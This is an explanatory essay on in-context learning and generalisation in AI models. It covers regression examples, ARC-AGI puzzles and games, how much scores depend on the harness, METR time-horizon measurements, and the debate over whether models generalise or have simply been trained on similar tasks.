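In-context learning means doing a new task from examples or experience in the model's input, with no change to its weights. Fitting a straight line shows how fixed weights can manage this. The network receives a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_k, y_k) and a further number x, and has to predict the y that belongs to x. In every list y is wx plus noise, but the slope w differs from list to list. Training lowers the average loss over many slopes,

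$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f_\theta(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_k,y_k,x) - y\right)^2\right].$$

The slope w differs from list to list, so a network that stored one slope in its weights would do badly. To reach a low loss, it has to estimate w from the pairs in each list. Its weights therefore hold a procedure for estimating slopes, which the network can apply to a list with a new slope without changing its weights.

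If the slopes and the noise both follow standard bell curves, the best prediction is ŵx, where

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{1 + \sum_i x_i^2}.$$

This is ridge regression, which fits a line but pulls its slope slightly towards zero. For the pairs (1, 0.8), (2, 1.6) and (3, 2.4), which lie on a line with slope 0.8, the estimated slope is 11.2/15, or about 0.75, so the prediction at x = 5 is about 3.7, while the true value is 4. Attention suits this calculation because the prediction is a sum of the earlier values y_i, each weighted by how its x_i compares with x, and attention also computes weighted sums of earlier tokens. Ordinary attention weights are positive and add up to one, so a real network can only approximate the formula.

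Whether training produces this procedure depends on how many tasks it includes. Suppose every training list had a slope of either −1 or 2. The best predictor for those lists weighs each known slope w_m by how well it fits the pairs:

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, e^{-E_m/2}}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2}}, \qquad E_m = \sum_i (y_i - w_m x_i)^2.$$

For the three pairs above, E is 20.2 for slope 2 and 45.4 for slope −1. Slope 2 gets nearly all the weight, and the prediction at x = 5 is 10. More pairs from the same line would only increase the weight on slope 2, which is the wrong slope.

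In 2023, Raventós and co-authors found both kinds of behaviour in transformers trained on regression tasks. Transformers trained on too few tasks acted like the second predictor and could not solve new tasks. Past a threshold number of training tasks, they acted like ridge regression and could solve new ones. The second predictor would still have done better on the finite set of training tasks, so the transformers' success on new tasks came from their inductive bias as well as from the data.

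In the same year, Yadlowsky and co-authors trained transformers on mixtures of function families, such as straight lines and sine waves. Given examples from one family, the networks identified it and predicted almost as well as possible. They often failed on functions outside the mixture, even simple ones such as a weighted sum of a line and a sine wave. In-context learning therefore depends on the range of training tasks, much as ordinary learning depends on the range of training inputs.

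Later work finds that the limit is gradual. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) trained a network to predict what happens next in small simulated worlds, each with a single special mechanism, then froze its weights and tested it on worlds that combined two mechanisms. It predicted the next state correctly 31.6% of the time with no observations from the new world, and 69.3% of the time with 256 observations. In a related test with unfamiliar parameter values, the network did better than a method that looked up the most similar observation, so it was doing more than copying. Unfamiliar physical forces were harder, and accuracy rose only from 11.7% to 32.9%.

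Almost any existing task may have appeared in a large pretrained model's training data, so *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) includes newly invented tasks. In one, each pixel's new red value is 255 minus its old blue value, its green value stays the same, and its new blue value is its old red value plus 128, wrapping around to 0 after 255. One example in the input lowered the models' error, and further examples lowered it more. The full rule was presumably not in the models' training data, though its parts, such as swapping and inverting colours, are common in image editing.

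### Changing the weights for a single puzzle

Much of the research on other ways to learn during use has centred on ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. According to the report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, people take about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. At least two untrained testers solved each ARC-AGI-2 task.

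Test-time training treats the example pairs of one puzzle as a tiny training set. *LoopSight* (2026) describes the steps for a small vision network that had first learned from ARC-AGI-1 puzzles:

1. Make altered copies of the example pairs. A square grid has eight rotations and reflections, for instance, so three pairs could become 24.
2. Train all the network's weights on these copies.
3. Let the adapted network answer ten altered versions of the test grid, then turn the answers back to the original orientation.
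4. Repeat the adaptation independently, and let all the answers vote. The puzzle counts as solved if either of the two most popular grids is exactly right.

In 2024, test-time training reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a model with 4 billion weights. The team also generated many artificial puzzles beforehand. According to NVIDIA, this meant the model only had to recognise and adapt patterns during the test. Some of the gain therefore came from training on a wider range of puzzles.

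### Searching for a program that fits

A solver can also look for a short program that reproduces every example. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, tried combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the private tasks. The search gets harder as programs get longer, because 100 operations can form a million programs of three steps and a trillion of six.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a solver that uses search without a neural network. It evolves programs and prefers those that describe the examples most compactly. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, at about $0.000035 per task. Combined with NVARC's network, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, which suggests that the two methods solve partly different sets of tasks.

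A language model can shorten the search by proposing likely programs. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026), the model writes a candidate rule in Python, runs it on the example pairs and revises it, for up to 30 steps. *Do LLMs have fluid intelligence?* gives a short trace of such a process, in which the model first proposes that the rule is a reflection. That program fails on the first example, so the model tries gravity instead, and the new program passes. A program that passes on the examples may still produce the wrong output for the test grid.

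Reasoning in words allows a looser kind of search, and it brought the first large jump for general-purpose models. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Its training had included the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 took longer. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026, four competition teams had passed 85% on the benchmark's private tasks, and the winner reached 91.25%.

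### Games without rules or goals

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, provides no examples. It consists of 135 games, each with several levels. At every turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and presses a key or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones and may add new ones.

The designers left out letters, numbers and everyday symbols, so the player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

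In regression terms, the player now has to choose the x values as well as fit the line, and good choices can save many actions. Suppose eight rules are possible and equally likely. Testing them one at a time may take seven actions. Three are enough if each action gives one result under half of the remaining rules and a different result under the other half. *Memento 3* (2026) builds an agent around this kind of elimination. The agent keeps a written rulebook and treats the games as deterministic, so a single contradiction removes a hypothesis and the remaining ones keep their relative odds.

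*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns the games entirely through notes. Its agents test ideas with short batches of actions, then write confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files. These files remain available when the conversation becomes too long for the model's input. The system trains no weights on the test games and runs offline on a single graphics processor. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. However, one of its two final entries used weights improved beforehand by reinforcement learning on recordings of the agent at work.

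Scores depend on the number of actions. Let h_l be the number of actions in the human baseline for level l and a_l the agent's number. The credit for the level is s_l = min(1.15, (h_l/a_l)²), and later levels count for more. For an agent that completes the first k of L levels, the formula in *Schema* (2026) works out to

$$\frac{2}{L(L+1)}\,\min\left(\frac{k(k+1)}{2},\ s_1 + 2s_2 + \dots + k\,s_k\right).$$

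An agent that completes three of a game's six levels at the human pace scores 6/21, or 28.6%. If it needs twice as many actions, it gets a quarter of the credit for each level, and its score drops to 7.1%. Blind trial and error therefore scores very low. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Ten people tried each game, and the baseline is the median among those who completed the level. When the foundation says people can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten did. An average person scores well below 100%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates 48% for the average tester on the public games.

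### How earlier models failed

At the launch in March the best general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Some of the next models did no better. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 replays by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and found recurring mistakes:

- The models saw what an action did but didn't turn it into a rule they could plan with. In one game, Opus 4.7 noticed by the sixth step that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint. It never concluded that it should turn the container and then dip it to reproduce the target picture.
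- They mistook a new game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout, and other games reminded the models of Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban.
- They won a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model held on to its theory and never recovered.

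The confusion with Breakout resembles the error of the regression network that had learned only two slopes and used the nearer one. The false theory about clicking is a shortcut that the model learned during use instead of during training, because it worked on the only level the model had seen.

Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, whereas GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but failed to commit to any. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is less direct because it did not return its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize had to use a separate mode to obtain it.

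### From under 1% to 100%

The scores then rose very quickly. The table shows selected results from 2026, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
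| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

These figures do not all come from the same test. They also depend on the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and interaction with a task.

In July, OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an open problem in mathematics, could hardly play simple puzzle games. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its recent moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI reran the 25 public games, this time keeping the model's reasoning and replacing old messages with a summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output as before.

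ARC Prize answered that it left provider-specific settings out of its standard set-up to make comparisons fair, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A common interface is fair in that every model is tested the same way, but it also prevents some models from using the form of memory they were trained to use.

By September ARC Prize was testing with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games, an unpublished set on which ARC Prize itself tests the developers' models:

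| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. This makes sense if the model's experience of a game serves the same purpose as the training examples in regression. A model that loses its earlier conclusions has to fit the line again at every turn, and longer reasoning only partly makes up for the loss.

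The harness explains only part of the rise. TNW pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that same harness, scores rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on it, according to Faisal, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Better models accounted for most of that improvement, and better memory accounted for most of the remaining gap to 100%.

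With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its notes show part of how it did this. It described each game in a compact code of its own, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position and state. With another harness, which let it run programs, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards as it met them, and used another script to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Opus 4.7 had lacked this check when it misread the effect of a click.

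### Harnesses that contain part of the answer

The Provider Adapter preserves what the model has worked out for itself and adds nothing about the games. Other harnesses include people's ideas about how to play. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other public games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that the model could perceive the games well enough, and that strategies designed for some games do not reliably work on others.

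More general harnesses appeared within months. Schema makes a model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and use the program to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing any weights. Those results cover only the public games, and the researchers used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80, then kept the better score. ARC Prize warns against reading much into public scores. To show why, it released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

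### Good at puzzles, lost in games

Some models score high on ARC-AGI-2 and close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A DeepSeek model from October scored 78.1% and 5.81%. ARC Prize's results table doesn't list the harness used for each score. The scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match Faisal's scores for the Provider Adapter, but it is unclear whether Inkling's do. Poor memory may therefore be part of the reason for Inkling's low ARC-AGI-3 score.

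Memory probably doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same pattern in July, and even with retained reasoning, its score on the public games was below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. ARC-AGI-2 gives the solver the evidence, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to find both the evidence and the goal. A model can evidently be good at the first without being good at the second.

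Training may also have prepared models for the older format. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of grid puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. The foundation believes something like this has happened, accidentally or deliberately. It cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. A model trained this way has less to learn during the test.

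### How far the result reaches

GPT-6 and its successors can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games from their own experience, using fewer actions than most people who complete them. Before the launch, the ARC Prize foundation expected that models might eventually finish the games but would need far more exploration than people. It now says that this is still true of brute-force methods but not of the leading models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

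The format may have been familiar to the models even though the games were new, because anyone can practise on the 25 public games or generate similar ones. The foundation acknowledges that it cannot fully discount such preparation. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, which limits how much this practice could help. There is a wider dispute about how far broad training explains the success of leading models.

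Fixed rules also make learning easier. In a deterministic game, one observation can refute a theory. If an action instead succeeds 60% of the time under one theory and 40% under another, reaching odds of 99 to 1 between them takes more than 50 tries on average. A level also ends when the player has won, so the model eventually finds out whether it was right, while many practical tasks never give such a clear signal.

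Action efficiency counts a model's moves but not the reasoning between them, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move without lowering its score. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted. Action efficiency measures how much experience a learner needs, which is what matters for generalisation, but it gives little indication of how much the learning costs.

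ARC Prize calls Astra's result a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation. It does not call the model an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it points out that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, will require new ideas instead of the discovery of existing rules. Faisal says ARC Prize plans to launch it in early 2027.

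## Whether today's leading models generalise or have been trained on more

Models such as GPT-6 can work out how to play games that were not in their training data. One possible explanation, which might be called the coverage view, is that they were trained on a very large number of similar tasks. On this view, models do well where their training data is dense and badly elsewhere, so they improve mainly because developers keep adding new kinds of tasks. Another possible explanation, the skill view, is that training on enough kinds of tasks produces a general problem-solving ability that carries over to the kinds developers left out. The difference matters for any job that nobody has built training tasks for.

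### The case for each view

In November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He was puzzled that they passed very hard tests but still made absurd mistakes in practice. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

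Sutskever's main explanation is his suspicion that developers take inspiration from the public tests when they build tasks for reinforcement learning, often without meaning to. In pretraining, they used all the text they could get, so they had little to choose. But somebody has to build the tasks for reinforcement learning, and he had heard that every company has teams doing this. If models trained on such tasks also generalise poorly, they will score well on the tests and disappoint elsewhere. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a worse career than a classmate who did nearly as well after 100 hours.

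The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a stronger claim in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*: neural networks fail on anything "far enough from the space of trained examples", and larger ones have not changed this. His claim goes back to experiments he did with small networks in the 1990s. One of his examples is a driverless car that hit an overturned double trailer. According to the computer scientist Phil Koopman, the system had not been trained on pictures of one and couldn't identify it. A person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus thinks that avoiding such a crash takes an abstract rule (don't run into big things), and that neural networks have no good way of acquiring such rules.

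Sutskever accepts part of the skill view. He said that more pretraining made a model better "at everything, more or less uniformly". The skill view holds that reinforcement learning on a wide enough range of tasks has a similar effect. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) argues that AI "generalises from more verifiable tasks to less verifiable ones". A task is verifiable if its answers can be checked quickly and accurately. Todd reports progress almost everywhere he looked. On one benchmark of realistic legal work, for instance, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

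The skill view predicts progress in many areas, but so does the coverage view if developers have been building training tasks in all of them. A rise from 0% to 16% on a law benchmark doesn't show whether the model got better at law by training on mathematics or by training on law.

Marcus's claim has a different weakness. It needs a way to measure "far enough" that doesn't depend on whether the model failed. Otherwise every success can count as proof that the task was close to the training data, and no result could count against the claim.

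### New answers to old questions

Some of the most striking results of 2026 were in mathematics. OpenAI announced results on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, notes that the new mathematical results from an OpenAI system that made headlines in August came with proofs that others could check.

No model can have memorised the proof of an open problem. The results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that networks only retrieve the nearest solution they have seen, because solving a long-standing problem requires finding something that specialists who had read much of the same literature did not. Small transformers trained on a narrow range of problems failed at far simpler combinations, such as two operations on letters in an unfamiliar order.

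However, an unsolved problem can still be very familiar to a language model. The statement of a well-known open problem appears throughout the mathematical literature, along with partial results, failed approaches and equivalent formulations. The games of ARC-AGI-3 are closer to the opposite case, since the player has never seen the screen before, but the rules are simple once found.

Mathematics also forgives failure. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of producing a correct proof in a single attempt. With 5,000 independent attempts, it will find at least one with a probability of

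$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%.$$

A proof checker picks out the correct proofs, so nobody needs to read the rest. A model with the same success rate at choosing a business strategy would produce 5,000 plans, about five of them good, with no quick way to tell which. The checker also lets developers reward large numbers of correct proofs during training without paying experts to grade them.

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, in an essay for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review (*「超知能」近づく？*), argued that the summer's mathematical results turned out to be less novel than they had looked once experts examined them. But a new theorem can rest on familiar methods, as most theorems that people prove do.

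Anyone who holds the coverage view must therefore accept that dense coverage of a field's methods can be enough for a model to go beyond what the field knew, which makes needing dense coverage much less of a limit than Marcus supposed. Anyone who holds the skill view must accept that models would be likely to succeed in mathematics even if their skill carried over to nothing else, because mathematics has an enormous literature and checkable answers.

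### Success and failure at research work

Work inside AI companies is a useful comparison because it mixes tasks that are easy to check with tasks that aren't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

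The 25% is hard to explain with a simple version of either view. Programming is one of the most heavily trained skills, and code that serves models can be tested for speed and correct output. The agents should have done better if coverage of programming in general were enough, or if general skill carried over easily. Public code may include little that resembles a large company's own serving system, which would fit the coverage view. But serving code may also be harder to write than a training run is to watch. The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret exactly, because researchers choose what to delegate and may have changed their choices between March and October.

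METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure progress on a common scale. It times people on each task, fits a curve for how a model's success rate declines as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks in its earlier collection as self-contained, well specified and possible to score automatically. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer tasks and more open-ended ones for METR's November update. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

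Models did less well on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet within a year, recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing tests. This seems inconsistent with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful.

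Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They plan to regularly test AI on long, messy tasks, and have begun with research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by agents built on leading models. Kapoor and colleagues take this as a sign that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, but they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and will repeat the test with newer models.

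The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work looks even wider in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). Naam extrapolated from benchmark scores and estimated that the best models of early September should succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. That is 133 times as long as OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work, which comes to about 12 minutes. When both figures were for the same models, the ratio was 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

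An 80% threshold is sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length, as one objection Naam lists suggests. If a fifth of office requests are impossible as stated, perhaps because a file is missing, even a perfect agent can't do better than 80% at any length. OpenAI's figures suggest that length isn't the main obstacle, since success falls only from 80% to 46% as tasks grow fifteenfold, from about 12 minutes to about three hours.

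### Far behind and improving quickly

Todd objects that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI not improving quickly at it. On a benchmark where experts and models score the same set of more than a thousand conceptual arguments, he finds that models have improved steadily over three years. He expects them to match experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. He concludes that AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify.

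Models' progress on open-ended tasks could lag by a fixed time while the gap in task length kept growing. METR estimates that the length of task models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. If open-ended tasks followed the same curve two years later, models would be 6.7 doublings behind on them, so the open-ended tasks they could handle would be about a hundredth as long.

| | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks, two years behind | Difference |
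|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 27 hours | 16 minutes | about 27 hours |
| A year later | 272 hours | 2.7 hours | about 269 hours |

The difference grows tenfold in a year, although the delay stays at two years. The delay matters to someone who needs an agent for a particular job, while someone comparing the two kinds of work will see the difference widen. The table is only an illustration, since nobody has measured open-ended work on this scale for long enough to know its rate. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

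Benchmarks of "unverifiable" tasks also have a selection problem. To measure performance on legal work or philosophical judgement, somebody has to write down what counts as a good answer or collect expert scores, which makes the task more checkable. The least checkable work, such as choosing a research direction whose value won't be clear for ten years, hardly appears in the data on either side of the debate.

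### Why test scores do not settle the matter

Judging whether a model has generalised requires knowing what it trained on. The leading developers don't publish their training sets, and full access would only partly help. Sutskever remarked that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its pretraining data, so any mistake might be due to something the data happened to support less well.

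Test questions also end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions in a test without having seen them, but it has seen a fifth of them with their answers and gets all of those right. Its score is 20% + 0.8 × 60%, or 68%. A set of new questions would reveal the 8-point difference if it were exactly as hard as the old one. This is difficult to arrange. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set, tiny changes in how people selected the photographs changed accuracy by more than ten points.

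Keeping test questions secret is a partial solution. *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests* (Linford, 2026) reports that a widely used index of AI tests had hidden 60% of them by October. Secrecy prevents a model from memorising answers, but it does not prevent the kind of preparation that Sutskever describes. A team that knows a test's format can build 100,000 similar tasks without seeing any of its questions. The resulting score shows that the model can do such tasks, but it is weak evidence of how well the model does tasks in other formats.

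Work that is rare in training data also tends to be difficult, because few people can do it, and hard to check, because people don't agree on the answer. Developers can build far more training tasks when a program can check the answers, so checkable tasks are usually familiar too. A model that fails to design a useful evaluation could therefore be failing because the task is unfamiliar, difficult or hard to check. METR partly controls for difficulty by measuring how long tasks take people. If two tasks each take a skilled person four hours and a model can do only one of them, human time can't explain the difference. But those four hours also reflect the person's years of training, and what is hard for people need not be hard for a model.

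### An experiment that could separate the two views

A developer could compare two copies of the same base model, pretrained on data from which one family of tasks, such as planning laboratory experiments, has been removed as thoroughly as possible. Both copies would receive reinforcement learning on hundreds of other families of tasks. One would also train on the removed family, while the other would use the same amount of computing power for more training on the other families. Both copies and the base model would then attempt new problems from the removed family, and experts would grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

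Let s₀ be the score of the base model, s_with that of the copy that trained on the family, and s_without that of the copy that didn't. The share of the improvement that carries over from other tasks is

$$r = \frac{s_{\text{without}} - s_0}{s_{\text{with}} - s_0}.$$

If the base model scores 10% and direct training raises this to 70%, a model that scores 60% without direct training has r = 0.83. One that scores 20% has r = 0.17. The value should be near 1 if the skill view is right and near 0 if the coverage view is right. Because all the models answer the same questions, question difficulty can't explain the differences between their scores.

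A single value of r would settle little, because it depends on how closely the remaining tasks resemble the ones left out. The developer should repeat the experiment with 10, 100 and 1,000 other task families. If r rises even when all the added families are unlike laboratory planning, the variety of training tasks is producing the skill. If r rises only when the added families include chemistry puzzles or project scheduling, the improvement comes from training on similar tasks. The test should also include families whose answers no program can check, because people disagree most about the leading models on those tasks.

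The weak point is filtering the training data. A first attempt to remove images like those in the tests from CLIP's training data left drawings behind, and advice about planning experiments is much harder to recognise than a drawing. Small models trained on a few subjects have shown patchy transfer between mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. But the skill view is about training on many subjects, and testing it at that breadth would take a developer's budget and private data.

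### How much experience people need

Sutskever's comparison with people involves two questions that are easily confused. One, which Patel singled out, is why models need so much more data than people to learn the same thing. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 160 million by the age of 15, while developers train language models on trillions. Sutskever thinks a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and wouldn't make some of the mistakes that models make.

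A learner's sample efficiency depends on how many examples it needs, and it can be poor even when the test inputs come from the training distribution. OOD accuracy is the learner's accuracy on inputs from outside that distribution. A learner can do well on one and badly on the other. The CoinRun agents needed thousands of levels, far more than a person would, but then played new levels as well as old ones. A ReLU network can learn a parabola from a few examples and still be wrong outside their range. More data of the same sort can make up for poor sample efficiency, but it may not improve OOD accuracy.

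When a task is so new that few examples of it exist, nobody can make up for slow learning with more data. The learner has to rely on what it already knows and the little it can observe.

Evolution may give people a head start in learning. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. That head start could help explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He doubts that it explains how well people learn mathematics and programming, because these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, and he infers that people have a better way of learning. That doesn't necessarily follow, since a student of programming also draws on much older abilities, such as planning and keeping track of objects. Sutskever also mentions the possibility that human neurons do more computing than we think.

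Patel also asked why it is so much easier to teach a person than a model. A senior researcher can show students some code, talk through a few decisions and let them pick up a way of thinking, without a program having to check and reward each step. Sutskever believes that people have a robust inner sense of how well they are doing, which lets a learner driver correct mistakes without a teacher. A similar sense would help a model most on the open-ended tasks where developers find it hardest to supply a reward.

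The comparison with people also depends on whether one counts training data. GPT-6 Astra trained on vastly more data than any person could take in, but on most levels of games new to both, it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them.
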